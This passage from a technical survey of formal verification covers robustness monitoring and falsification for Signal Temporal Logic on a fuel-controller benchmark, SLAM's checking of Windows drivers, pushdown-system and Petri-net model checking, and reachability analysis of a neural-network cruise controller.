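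φ ::= f(x) > 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U_[a,b] φ

where x stands for the signals and f is a function that turns their current values into one number. For example, |µ| < 0.05 is 0.05 − |µ| > 0. The formula φ U_[a,b] ψ holds at time t if ψ holds at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ holds from t to t′. F_[a,b] and G_[a,b] mean "at some time" and "at all times" between t + a and t + b.

An error of 4.9 per cent and an error of 0.1 per cent both satisfy the overshoot requirement, but an engineer would want to know which of them occurred. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas therefore gave temporal formulas a numerical value, called robustness, and Alexandre Donzé and Maler developed the idea for STL. The robustness ρ(φ, t) of a formula φ at time t follows these rules:

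- ρ(f(x) > 0, t) = f(x(t))
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(G_[a,b] φ, t) is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(F_[a,b] φ, t) is the maximum over the same times
- ρ(φ U_[a,b] ψ, t) is the maximum, over the same times t′, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest value of ρ(φ, ·) between t and t′

Suppose that the throttle opens at time 0 and a monitor takes six samples of the error e = |µ|:

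| Time (s) | e | 0.05 − e | 0.02 − e | Lowest value of 0.02 − e over the next 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.020 | −0.020 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.010 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.020 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.010 | |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.015 | |

The robustness of G_[0,5] (e < 0.05) at time 0 is the lowest number in the third column, 0.010, so the run satisfies this formula with a margin of one percentage point. For G_[1,5] (e < 0.02), the lowest number in the fourth column between 1 and 5 seconds is −0.020, so the run violates the formula by two percentage points. A more lenient engineer might only require that the error drop below 2 per cent within three seconds and stay there for two seconds, written F_[0,3] G_[0,2] (e < 0.02). The robustness of this formula is the highest number in the last column, 0.005.

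Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, prove two properties that justify these rules. First, a run satisfies a formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is exactly zero, the run may do either. Second, if a run satisfies a formula with robustness r, every other run whose signals always differ from it by less than r also satisfies the formula. In the example, µ could change by any amount less than 0.010 at every moment without violating the overshoot requirement.

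The robustness value depends on the units, however. In terms of λ, the overshoot inequality is 0.735 − |λ − 14.7| > 0, and the same run has a robustness of 0.147 instead of 0.010.

### The sliding-window algorithm

A monitor works through a formula from the inside out and computes a robustness signal for each subformula, as in the columns of the table. Negation and conjunction each take one pass over the samples. Timed operators need the minimum or maximum over a moving window. If the signal has n samples and each window holds w of them, recomputing the minimum at every position takes about n × w steps.

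Donzé and colleagues avoid this with a method by Daniel Lemire. For a minimum, the monitor keeps a list of candidates. When a new sample arrives, it deletes all earlier candidates that are at least as large, because the new sample is smaller or equal and will stay in the window longer. It also deletes the oldest candidate once the window has moved past it. The first candidate left is always the minimum. For the last column of the table, the list develops as follows:

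| New sample of 0.02 − e | Candidates | Minimum of the last three samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.020 | |
| −0.020 | −0.020 | |
| −0.010 | −0.020, −0.010 | −0.020 |
| 0.005 | −0.020, −0.010, 0.005 | −0.020 |
| 0.010 | −0.010, 0.005, 0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.015 | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 | 0.005 |

Each sample enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the total work is proportional to n, however long the window is. The algorithm handles "until" by rewriting it with simpler operators:

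φ U_[a,b] ψ ≡ F_[a,b] ψ ∧ G_[0,a] (φ U ψ).

In tests by Donzé and colleagues, evaluating a timed "eventually" on 100,000 samples took about 0.02 seconds, compared with 17 to 27 seconds using the tool DP-TaLiRo. A formula of size 50 took about 25 microseconds per sample.

The running time depends less favourably on the size of the formula. The algorithm draws straight lines between samples, and two such signals can cross between sample times, which adds new points to their minimum. The total time is at most proportional to |φ| × dʰ × n, where d is a constant and h is the greatest number of nested conjunctions and "until" operators. Donzé and colleagues construct formulas for which the number of points grows exponentially. In their experiments with random formulas and signals, a nesting depth of 20 sometimes multiplied the number of points by more than 10,000. They doubt that people write such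 formulas, because deeply nested timed operators are hard to understand. A monitor that evaluates formulas only at fixed sample times avoids this growth, since every subformula then has one value per sample.

### Monitoring while the system runs

An online monitor has to produce results before the run is complete. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) compute an interval that contains the robustness of every possible continuation of the run. They treat each sample that has not yet arrived as the whole range of values it could take.

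Suppose that e in the example can never exceed 1. After the samples at 0 and 1 second, the robustness of G_[0,5] (e < 0.05) must lie between −0.95 and 0.010. If the next sample were 0.06, the upper bound would fall to −0.010. A violation would then be certain, so the simulation could stop at once. Stopping early cut simulation time by 10 to 20 per cent in most of Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments, while the monitor added less than 1 per cent.

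The monitor must store each value for as long as some window can still include it. For F_[0,3] G_[0,2] (e < 0.02), it stores values for at most 3 + 2 = 5 seconds, or about 500 samples at 100 samples per second. It can usually store fewer, because the sliding-window method discards values that can no longer be the minimum or maximum. If a formula has no time limit, the memory needed could grow indefinitely, but common cases such as G φ need only a running minimum in addition to what φ requires.

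### What a verdict on one run supports

A negative robustness proves that the recorded signals violate the formula, but the recording can differ from what the engine did. It can miss a peak between two samples, and sensors have errors. Jin and colleagues allow for an oxygen sensor that is off by 1 per cent, which shifts µ by about 0.010. If the monitor reads that sensor, the settling margin of 0.005 is too small to be sure that the real error settled in time. If the signals come from a simulation, the verdict applies to the model, which may differ from the engine.

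A positive robustness value means that the specification also holds for every run whose signals stay within that margin of the tested run, but it does not show which inputs produce such runs. Opening the throttle to 71 degrees instead of 69 switches the controller into power mode, which has a different target. A large margin at 69 degrees is therefore no evidence that the specification holds at 71.

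Monitoring takes little computation because it evaluates one run and needs no model, only a source of signals. To prove a requirement for the controller, a verifier must cover every throttle signal and engine speed that the requirement allows. Even if the throttle signal has only ten constant segments and the engine speed is constant, there are 11 numbers to choose. Trying ten values for each takes 10¹¹ simulations. In 2014 a simulation of the detailed model took about five seconds, so running them all one after another would have taken more than 15,000 years, without testing any values in between. No algorithm can verify all models that combine modes with differential equations, since even reachability is undecidable for them.

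### Falsification by optimisation

Falsification tools search for an input that violates the requirement. They simulate the model, compute the robustness of the run, and use an optimiser to choose a new input whose robustness should be lower. If the robustness becomes negative, the tool has found a counterexample that anyone can check by repeating the simulation. If the tool stops after a thousand simulations without finding one, it has not proved that the model meets the requirement, because an untried input might violate it.

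Jin and colleagues ran the falsification tool S-TaLiRo on eight requirements, with up to 1,000 simulations each. It found a violation of only one, which requires the ratio to settle within a second after the controller leaves power mode. It found that violation in the first simulation on all three models. Later studies made the problem easier for the tools. *Falsification Problems*, by Arizona State University's CPS Lab, lets the height and period of the throttle pulses vary during a run. *Results on the Falsification Benchmarks* (Dokhanchi, 2018) shows a throttle signal, found by S-TaLiRo, that makes the powertrain violate a requirement.

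The ARCH-COMP competition compares such tools every year. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give results for ten trials per tool, with up to 1,500 simulations in each. The throttle had ten constant segments. The table shows how many trials found a violation, with the average number of simulations in brackets:

| Tool | How it chooses inputs | Error below 0.008 from 1 to 5 s after a throttle change | Error always below 0.007 |
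|---|---|---|---|
| random search | uniformly at random | 0 | 10 (25.1) |
| ARIsTEO | searches a fast approximation of the model | 10 (5.9) | 10 (3.5) |
| ATheNA | combines robustness with a hand-written score | 9 (242.2) | 10 (16.4) |
| FlexiFal | fits a decision tree to earlier runs | 10 (32.6) | 10 (200) |
| ForeSee | searches over parts of the formula | 10 (2.5) | 10 (1) |
| GLLMPro | asks GPT-5 for promising inputs | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.1) |
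| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 10 (101.8) | 10 (9.1) |

These limits are much stricter than the original 0.02 and 0.05, so the violations do not show that the controller breaks the 2014 requirements. The organisers re-checked most of the submitted inputs. They could not confirm some of ARIsTEO's inputs because the file format had rounded throttle angles just below the 61.2-degree limit up to the limit itself.

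GLLMPro's prompts contain the requirement and the robustness of earlier attempts. Its results are impressive, but GPT-5 may have known about the fuel controller model from its training data, since the benchmark has been public since 2014 and the prompts keep the original signal names.

ForeSee addresses a weakness in using robustness to guide an optimiser. The settling requirement combines throttle angles in degrees with errors of a few thousandths. Whenever the throttle is not changing, the robustness of "rise ∨ fall → …" is usually the distance in degrees from a rise or fall, and the much smaller settling error has no effect on it. The optimiser then gets no information about how well the controller settles. ForeSee avoids comparing numbers on such different scales by choosing which parts of the formula to evaluate numerically.

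Some methods are designed to support a conclusion even when the search finds no violation. Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates the share of inputs that cause violations, with 95 per cent confidence bounds. Its estimates look unreliable on this benchmark. For the settling requirement, the bounds were 59 and 73 per cent, but random search found no violations and the organisers' checker confirmed none of those Part-X reported. For a limit of 0.007 in power mode, both bounds were zero, even though two other tools found confirmed violations in all ten trials.

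In *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark* (2017), Roohi, Wang and colleagues drew statistical conclusions from simulations of the most detailed model. Their result covers at least 98 per cent of the possible initial operating conditions, so the rest could still include a dangerous one.

### Mixed-integer encodings

If time advances in fixed steps up to a limit and the model is linear, a solver can search all inputs at once. Vasumathi Raman and co-authors used this approach in 2014 to plan a controller's next inputs. For every inequality f(x) > 0 and every step t, the encoding adds a variable z_t that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

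f(x_t) ≤ M z_t and f(x_t) ≥ −M (1 − z_t),

where M is larger than any value of |f|. If z_t is 1, f cannot be negative, and if z_t is 0, f cannot be positive. Further linear constraints combine these variables. For "always" over n steps, z ≤ z_t must hold for each step, and z ≥ z₁ + … + zₙ − (n − 1).

To check a requirement φ, the engineer uses the solver to look for a run that satisfies ¬φ. If the solver shows that none exists, this proves that every run of the discrete model satisfies φ up to the time limit, apart from rounding errors and cases where f is exactly zero. Falsification cannot provide such a proof.

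The problem is NP-hard even without temporal operators. Replacing each variable pᵢ in a propositional formula with xᵢ > 0, where xᵢ is an input that the solver can choose freely, gives an STL formula. Some input satisfies this STL formula exactly when the propositional formula is satisfiable. In practice, the difficulty depends mostly on the number of 0-1 variables. A 50-second run in steps of 0.01 seconds has 5,000 steps, so each inequality adds 5,000 of these variables. In 2022, Vince Kurtz and Hai Lin published an encoding that uses fewer of them. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses SMT solvers instead, which extend SAT solvers with arithmetic.

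The engine's equations are nonlinear. An engineer can approximate them with linear equations, but Jin and colleagues warn that such approximations are valid only near one operating point.

Discrete time also needs a justification. In *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) assume that signals do not change between clock ticks. An STL formula is then true exactly when its discrete version is true. Their tool translates the discrete version into LTL and checks it with SPIN. With a tick of one millisecond, "within 180 to 240 ms" becomes "within 180 to 240 ticks". They applied the method to a 33-node model of the heart.

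The assumption is true for signals that a computer produces once per tick. For physical signals, Roop and colleagues propose sampling at least twice as fast as the highest frequency in the signal, but this can still miss violations. If a sine wave with a peak of 1 is sampled five times in every two periods, the highest sample can be 0.951. A check of the samples would miss that the wave exceeds a limit of 0.96.

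### Reachable sets and SMT solvers

Reachability tools treat time as continuous. For each short time interval, they compute a set containing every state the model could be in under the allowed inputs and disturbances. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) evaluates STL formulas directly on these sets. Suppose the set for some interval allows errors e between 0.01 and 0.03. Then e < 0.05 is true, e < 0.005 is false, and e < 0.02 is undetermined. These values are combined step by step to evaluate the whole formula. For example, "true or undetermined" is true, and "false or undetermined" is undetermined.

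If the result is "true", all runs of the model satisfy the formula up to the time limit. An undetermined result may only mean that the computed sets are too large. Besset and colleagues identify the sets responsible and use smaller time steps to recompute only those sets, which removed much of the uncertainty for a nonlinear oscillator.

Smaller steps do not always help. Suppose the error drops below 0.02 for a moment in every run, but at a different time in each. F_[0,5] (e < 0.02) then holds on all runs, but there is no single time when the error is below 0.02 for every state in the set, so the verdict stays undetermined. In 2016 Hendrik Roehm and co-authors published a method that translates STL into a logic about reachable sets. Besset and colleagues describe the translation as sound and complete, but note that it restricts the time steps and time ranges a formula can use. In 2024 Florian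 Lercher and Matthias Althoff added a fourth truth value, which separates "not computed far enough yet" from real ambiguity. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) is about the related task of finding parameters that make a system satisfy a formula.

In *Meeting a powertrain verification challenge* (2015), Duggirala, Fan and colleagues used the reachability tool C2E2 to verify one of the benchmark's models, to their knowledge for the first time. The most detailed model is harder to verify. Jin and colleagues explain that a precise analysis has to treat each cell of a lookup table as a separate mode. They also explain that the state of a variable delay includes everything still on its way to the sensor, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe.

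Kyungmin Bae and Jia Lee showed in 2019 how to check STL with SMT solvers without fixing a time grid. A formula's truth value can change only when one of its inequalities changes or a time window opens or closes. Their method allows at most N such changes and treats their times as unknown real numbers. The solver looks for a run that violates the formula. If it finds none, no violation with up to N changes exists within the time limit, but one with N + 1 changes might, just as bounded model checking can miss an error one step beyond its limit. STLmc, a later tool from Bae's group, checks whether the robustness always stays above a threshold ε chosen by the user. An engineer could set ε to 0.010, the error of the oxygen sensor, to reject any controller whose overshoot margin can be smaller than that error.

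## Recursive programs, counters and Windows device drivers

The fuel controller has infinitely many states because its signals are real numbers. Ordinary software can have infinitely many states even without real numbers, because functions can call themselves to any depth and a program can keep creating threads. In early 2000, Microsoft Research started the SLAM project to check automatically that C programs use external libraries correctly (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004, *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*). Its main application became device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware.

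A Windows driver must follow the rules of the kernel interface. For example, it must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a spinlock, a lock that protects data shared by several threads, so it must never acquire a spinlock it already holds. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) explains how the SLAM tool checks such rules and what Microsoft found with it.

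### Boolean programs and false alarms

Consider a driver that contains these lines:

```
if (x > 0) acquire(lock);
copy the data;
if (x > 0) release(lock);
```

The rule is a safety property, and a small automaton can track whether the lock is free or held. SLAM inserts this automaton into the C program, so that breaking the rule means reaching a special error function. It then replaces the C program with a Boolean program, which has the same branches, loops and function calls but only true-or-false variables, each recording whether some condition on the original data is true. When the Boolean program lacks the information to decide a branch, it may take either side. Every run of the C program is therefore also a run of the Boolean program, but the latter may have extra runs that cause false alarms.

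SLAM removes false alarms by adding variables only when it needs them:

1. The first Boolean program has one variable, for "the lock is held". Both tests of x are free choices, so the model checker finds a path that skips the first line and then releases a lock the driver never acquired.
2. SLAM follows this path through the C program and collects the conditions on the data. The path needs x > 0 to be false and then true, although x has not changed. A theorem prover confirms that no value of x allows this.
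3. From that proof, SLAM picks out the condition x > 0 and adds a variable for it.
4. In the new Boolean program both tests read the same variable. The model checker finds no path to the error, so the C program obeys the rule.

If the prover had found a suitable x in the second step, the path would have been a real error. This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Edmund Clarke and co-authors automated it for hardware at about the same time.

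The loop may never end. Suppose a program increases i and j together for any number of rounds, then decreases them together until i is 0, and fails if j is not 0. The condition i = j is enough to prove the program correct at once, but a tool might add the condition i = 1 after one false alarm, i = 2 after the next, and so on forever. In practice, though, SLAM reached a definite answer in over 96 per cent of cases on large classes of drivers.

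### What SLAM found in Windows drivers

Microsoft packaged SLAM with a set of rules as Static Driver Verifier. Microsoft had already tested its 30 sample drivers for Windows Server 2003 well, but the first version of the tool still found about one real error per driver. Errors in sample drivers spread because other companies copy the code. During Windows 7 development, the tool ran after all the other tools and still found 270 real errors in 140 drivers.

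In the 2009 version, 90 per cent of the defects reported in drivers for an older interface were real, compared with 98 per cent for a newer one. Microsoft had written the rules for the newer interface while designing it, and the designers tried to change the interface wherever a rule was hard to express. Another test checked 100 drivers against 80 rules. These 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, and the largest driver had about 30,000 lines.

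Writing the rules was difficult at first. A senior manager remarked that "it takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules". By 2009, engineers and interns without a background in verification had written or revised about 150 of the more than 210 rules.

These results come from the tool's developers, who had no reliable data on other companies' drivers. The 270 errors are still good evidence that the method works on real code, since less demanding tools had already been run on it. A pass is less conclusive because SLAM checks a driver together with simplified, hand-written versions of the Windows functions it calls. If one of these leaves out something the real function can do, SLAM can miss an error. SLAM also could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, or prove properties that depend on linked data structures in memory.

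Software verifiers still leave many problems unsolved. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the yearly competition SV-COMP, which allows 15 minutes of processor time per task. CPAchecker won the category for checking whether C programs can reach an error function. It solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks, or 56 per cent, with two false alarms and no wrong proofs. Another 365 of its answers were correct but did not count, because no validator confirmed the required evidence. Many of the tasks depend on arrays, floating-point numbers or memory structures, which matter less for driver rules.

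### Four rules and infinitely many states

A Boolean program has finitely many variables, but its call stack can grow without limit. The standard model for this is a pushdown system. It has finitely many control states, finitely many stack symbols, and finitely many rules of the form

(p, A) → (q, w).

When the system is in control state p with symbol A on top of the stack, it may move to control state q and replace A with w, a string of at most two symbols. An empty w models a return from a function, one symbol models a step inside a function, and two symbols model a call. The control state holds the global variables, and the stack symbols hold each function's local variables and the place where it will continue. A configuration is a control state together with the whole stack.

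Suppose a driver function handles requests. If another request is waiting, the function calls itself to handle that request and then takes the lock, which the programmer forgot to release. Otherwise the function returns.

| Rule | Transition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | (free, call) → (free, call take) | the function calls itself and will take the lock afterwards |
| R2 | (free, call) → (free, empty) | no request is waiting, so the function returns |
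| R3 | (free, take) → (held, empty) | the function takes the lock and returns |
| R4 | (held, take) → (error, empty) | the function tries to take a lock that is already held |

Applying R1 n times from (free, call) gives a stack with "call" on top of n copies of "take". Each n gives a different configuration, so four rules describe infinitely many states. A test with one nested request would pass, because the function then takes the lock only once and the error occurs only if it takes the lock twice.

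### Saturation

The set of configurations from which the error is reachable is also infinite, but a finite automaton can describe it. J. Richard Büchi showed that a finite automaton can recognise the set of reachable stacks of any pushdown system, though his construction took exponential time. Didier Caucal found a polynomial-time method, which Ahmed Bouajjani, Javier Esparza and Oded Maler simplified and adapted to model checking in 1997. *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (Carayol and Hague, 2014) surveys the method.

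The automaton reads a stack from top to bottom, starting in the state named after the configuration's control state. In our example it has the states free, held and error, plus an accepting state s. Let ⊥ mark the bottom of the stack. At first, the only transitions lead from error to s and from s to s, on every symbol, so the automaton accepts exactly the configurations that are already in the error state. The algorithm then applies one rule until nothing changes:

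If the system has a rule (p, A) → (q, w), and the automaton can get from q to r by reading w, the algorithm adds a transition from p to r that reads A.

| Step | Rule | New transition | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R4 | held –take→ error | w is empty, so r is error itself |
| 2 | R3 | free –take→ held | w is empty |
| 3 | R2 | free –call→ free | w is empty |
| 4 | R1 | free –call→ held | free –call→ free –take→ held |
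| 5 | R1 | free –call→ error | free –call→ held –take→ error |
| 6 | R1 | free –call→ s | free –call→ error –take→ s |

No further transition is possible. The automaton accepts the initial configuration, with "call" above ⊥, along the path free –call→ error –⊥→ s, so the driver can reach the error. The automaton rejects the configuration with a single "take" above ⊥, because no transition from held reads ⊥.

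Releasing the lock right after using it repairs the function and changes R3 to (free, take) → (free, empty). The algorithm now adds only held –take→ error, free –take→ free and free –call→ free, and the automaton rejects the initial configuration. This proves that the repaired function is correct for any number of nested requests, whereas a search up to some stack depth would not cover deeper stacks.

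The algorithm must end because each new transition joins a control state, a symbol and an automaton state, and here there are only 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 such combinations. The answer is exact because every new transition stands for steps the system can take. A good implementation needs time proportional to |Q|² × |Δ|, where |Q| is the number of control states and |Δ| is the number of rules.

Step 4 of the table in effect summarizes the function by recording that the lock can be held at the return if it is free at the call. SLAM's own model checker computes such summaries for each function and stores them compactly as binary decision diagrams, because n global variables give 2ⁿ control states. Reachability is EXPTIME-complete for Boolean programs, compared with PSPACE-complete for a product of finite components.

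### LTL becomes cheaper than CTL

On finite graphs, CTL has the better worst case. With a call stack, the order reverses once the formula is fixed:

| Logic | Finite graph | Finite graph, fixed formula | Pushdown system | Pushdown system, fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | NL-complete | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial time |
| CTL | P-complete | NL-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

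*Algorithmic metatheorems for decidable LTL model checking over infinite systems* (2009) gives the results for LTL on pushdown systems. The checker combines the Büchi automaton for the negated formula with the control states and leaves the stack unchanged. It then looks for a control state p and a top symbol A from which the system can pass through an accepting state and return to p with A on top, without touching anything below the original A. The system can then repeat those steps forever. Saturation finds such pairs in polynomial time, and the exponential factor comes only from the automaton for the formula.

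Walukiewicz (2000) proved in *Model checking CTL Properties of Pushdown Systems* that checking CTL formulas on pushdown systems is EXPTIME-complete. Laura Bozzelli showed in 2007 that this remains true for some fixed formulas. A pushdown system can read the lower part of its stack only by removing what lies above, so checking the stack on a single run destroys it. CTL model checking is harder because a formula can require the check on a side branch while the main path keeps its stack.

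The hardness proof can use this to encode a Turing machine. The main path writes the machine's successive configurations onto the stack. Side branches remove symbols from the stack to compare a square with its copy in the previous configuration, and the formula requires at each step that none of them finds a mistake. The main path can also go back down the stack to try a second continuation, which lets it explore a tree of computations. The length of the tape affects only the number of control states, so one formula works for all lengths.

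Since P is strictly contained in EXPTIME, this gap between the two logics does not depend on any conjecture. It matters only for requirements that need branching time. SLAM's rules are safety properties and need only reachability. The reset requirement AG EF red lies in between. It uses only EF and negation, and Walukiewicz showed that checking this part of CTL is PSPACE-complete.

A stack with only one kind of symbol, apart from the bottom marker, is a counter. *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes* (2009) shows that checking CTL formulas on systems with one such counter is PSPACE-complete, even for some fixed formulas.

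### Petri nets

Programs can also have several counters, for example the numbers of threads at different points in the code. A Petri net models this with places that hold tokens and transitions that remove and add tokens. Equivalently, each transition is a list of whole numbers to add to the counters, and it can fire only if no counter drops below zero. Here is a net for threads that share a lock:

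| Transition | Waiting threads | Free locks | Threads using the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| create a thread | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| take the lock | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| release it and finish | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The net starts at (0, 1, 0). Creating five threads takes it to (5, 1, 0), and when one of them takes the lock, it moves to (4, 0, 1). A second thread cannot then take the lock, because the middle counter would become −1. The net has infinitely many states because the first counter has no limit.

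Esparza proved in the 1990s that LTL is decidable on Petri nets if its basic facts are about which transition fires, while CTL is undecidable. Extra tokens never prevent a transition from firing, so if a sequence of transitions ends with at least as many tokens in every place as it started with, the net can repeat it forever. Every infinite run contains such sequences, so an LTL checker only has to look for a reachable one that passes through an accepting state of the formula's automaton.

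CTL is undecidable for Petri nets because its formulas can test whether a counter is zero. Marvin Minsky had shown that a program can simulate any Turing machine if it has two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. A Petri net can increase and decrease counters but cannot test them for zero, so it can only guess that a counter is zero and carry on, perhaps wrongly. A CTL formula can require that whenever the net makes this guess, no possible next step removes a token from that counter. As with the stack, the formula uses a side branch to check memory without changing it. An LTL formula about transitions cannot do this because it can refer only to the steps that a run takes, not to those it could have taken. LTL becomes undecidable too if its formulas can also use the basic fact "this place is empty".

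### Coverability and reachability

To show that two threads never use the lock at once, a checker determines whether the net can reach any state with *at least* two tokens in the last place. This is the coverability problem. Our net can't reach such a state, because the last two counters always add up to 1.

Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete. Richard Lipton proved the lower bound in 1976 and Charles Rackoff the upper bound in 1978. Rackoff showed that if any run covers the target, then some run of at most doubly exponential length also covers it. A checker can guess that run step by step in exponential space, because numbers up to 2^(2ⁿ) take about 2ⁿ bits to store. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) improves Rackoff's bound and shows that the new bound is optimal under a complexity assumption.

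In the reachability problem, a run must end with an *exact* number of tokens in every place. For example, we may want to know whether a program can finish with no thread and no memory buffer left over. The run must use up every surplus token, which makes the problem much harder. Researchers have known for over 40 years that it is decidable, but its complexity remained open until *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) gave a lower bound that matches the known upper bound.

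The Ackermann function is defined using a series of functions. Let A₁(n) = 2n, and let Aₖ₊₁(n) be the result of applying Aₖ n times, starting from 1. Then A₂(n) is 2ⁿ, and A₃(n) is a tower of n twos, so A₃(4) = 2^(2^(2²)) = 65,536. The Ackermann function is Aₙ(n), so it moves up the series as n grows. Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and the fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos. Some small nets therefore need so many steps to reach their target that nobody could write the number out in digits.

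If the number of counters is fixed at d, the computation needed stays at a fixed level of the series. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) gave an upper bound at level d + 4. According to *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026), the best upper bound is now level d, while the lower bound is around level d/2. Coverability is enough for checking safety rules like the one about the lock, so an engineer can usually avoid the harder reachability problem.

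### Two recursive threads

A pushdown system can describe one recursive thread, and a Petri net can describe any number of non-recursive threads. But no algorithm can decide whether two recursive threads that share even a few finite-valued variables can reach an error. The threads' two stacks can act as the tape of a Turing machine, where one stack holds the squares to the left of the head and the other holds those to the right. To move the head to the right, the second thread removes its top symbol and passes it through a shared variable to the first thread, which puts it on its own stack. An algorithm that could decide whether the threads reach an error would therefore solve the halting problem. G. Ramalingam published a proof of this undecidability in 2000.

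Shaz Qadeer and Jakob Rehof showed in 2005 that the problem becomes decidable if the checker considers only runs with at most k context switches, where one thread stops and another continues. Such a run has at most k + 1 stretches, and only one stack changes in each. A checker can guess the values of the shared variables at each switch and use saturation on one thread at a time. With ten possible combinations of values and four switches, there are 10⁴ guesses to try. The method does not limit the depth of the stacks or the number of steps between switches.

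A check with a bound of k misses errors that need more than k context switches, but some serious errors need very few. Remote Agent's lost signal takes two, from the daemon to the process that sends the signal and back. SLAM handles only sequential programs, but Qadeer and Dinghao Wu used it on concurrent ones by translating all runs with two context switches into a sequential program. *Model-Checking of Ordered Multi-Pushdown Automata* (2012) studies a different restriction, in which the stacks are ordered and the system can remove symbols only from the first nonempty one.

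Checking a fixed LTL formula is coNP-complete when the number of context switches is bounded by k, according to *Algorithmic metatheorems*. For CTL, *Model checking Branching-Time Properties of Multi-Pushdown Systems is Hard* (2012) proves that the complexity is at least a tower of exponentials whose height grows linearly with k.

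## Hybrid models and a neural cruise controller

A car's cruise control is a program that acts at fixed moments on quantities that change continuously. Engineers call models of such systems hybrid. The ARCH-COMP competition, whose falsification tools searched for faults in the engine fuel controller, also has a category for machines controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) gives the latest results for that category's 12 benchmarks, including an adaptive cruise controller.

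### Two cars and a small network

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed but slows the car down when it gets too close to the one in front. In the benchmark, each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a. If c is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands, the equations for each car are

x′ = v, v′ = a, a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001 v²,

where the prime means "rate of change". The third equation makes the real acceleration approach the commanded one gradually, and its last term is air drag.

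A neural network chooses c for the rear car. It has five layers of 20 ReLU units each, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026), which tests a new verification method on the previous year's benchmarks. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. The network receives the set speed (30), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance to the front car and the difference in speed. Every 0.1 seconds it issues a new command, which stays in force until the next one.

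The front car suddenly brakes with c = −2. For the next five seconds, the rear car must keep a safe distance that grows with its speed. In STL, the requirement is

G_[0,5] (x_front − x_rear ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_rear).

It must hold for all of these starting values, here in metres and seconds:

| | Front car | Rear car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
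| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the requirement. The tool immrax took 0.12 seconds, JuliaReach 0.49, CROWN-Reach 2.92 and CORA 3.18. The task is fairly easy, because the cars start at least 79 metres apart and the safe distance at that point is at most 52.3 metres.

immrax was fastest, but it checked a different model, in which the network adjusts its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. On a pendulum benchmark, the same change reversed the verdict. immrax found a violation there, while the other three tools proved that the pendulum with sampled control meets its requirement. Simplified equations can matter as much. *NNV* (2020), an earlier paper on this kind of cruise controller, trained a network on a linear model of the cars. The network worked quite well on that model, but every test with a nonlinear model came out unsafe.

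### One step of a reachable set

A hybrid automaton is a finite graph with real-valued variables. Its state is a location in the graph and a value for each variable. While the automaton is in a location, the variables follow that location's differential equations, or any path whose rates of change stay within given bounds. As in the pacemaker's timed automata, transitions can have guards and can reset variables. A timed automaton is the special case in which every variable is a clock.

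The cruise controller needs only one location. Its variables are the positions, speeds and accelerations of both cars, the current command and a clock. When the clock reaches 0.1, the automaton takes a transition back to the same location, which resets the clock and replaces the command with the network's new output.

The tools compute sets that contain every state the automaton can reach. To show how one step works, suppose that a tool has found that the network's first command lies between 0 and 0.5 for all starting values. For the first 0.1 seconds, simple interval arithmetic then gives these bounds:

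1. The rear car's acceleration starts at 0 and changes at a rate between about −0.09 and 0.91, so it stays between −0.01 and 0.1.
2. The rear car's speed therefore stays between 29.999 and 30.21.
3. The front car's acceleration falls to −0.42 at the lowest, so its speed stays between 31.958 and 32.2.
4. The distance grows at a rate between 31.958 − 30.21 = 1.748 and 32.2 − 29.999 = 2.201, so after 0.1 seconds it is between 79.17 and 100.23.

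The safe distance is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.21, or about 52.3, so no run breaks the rule in this step. The tool then computes which commands the network could output for the new intervals and repeats the calculation until it has covered all 50 steps.

### False alarms and growing errors

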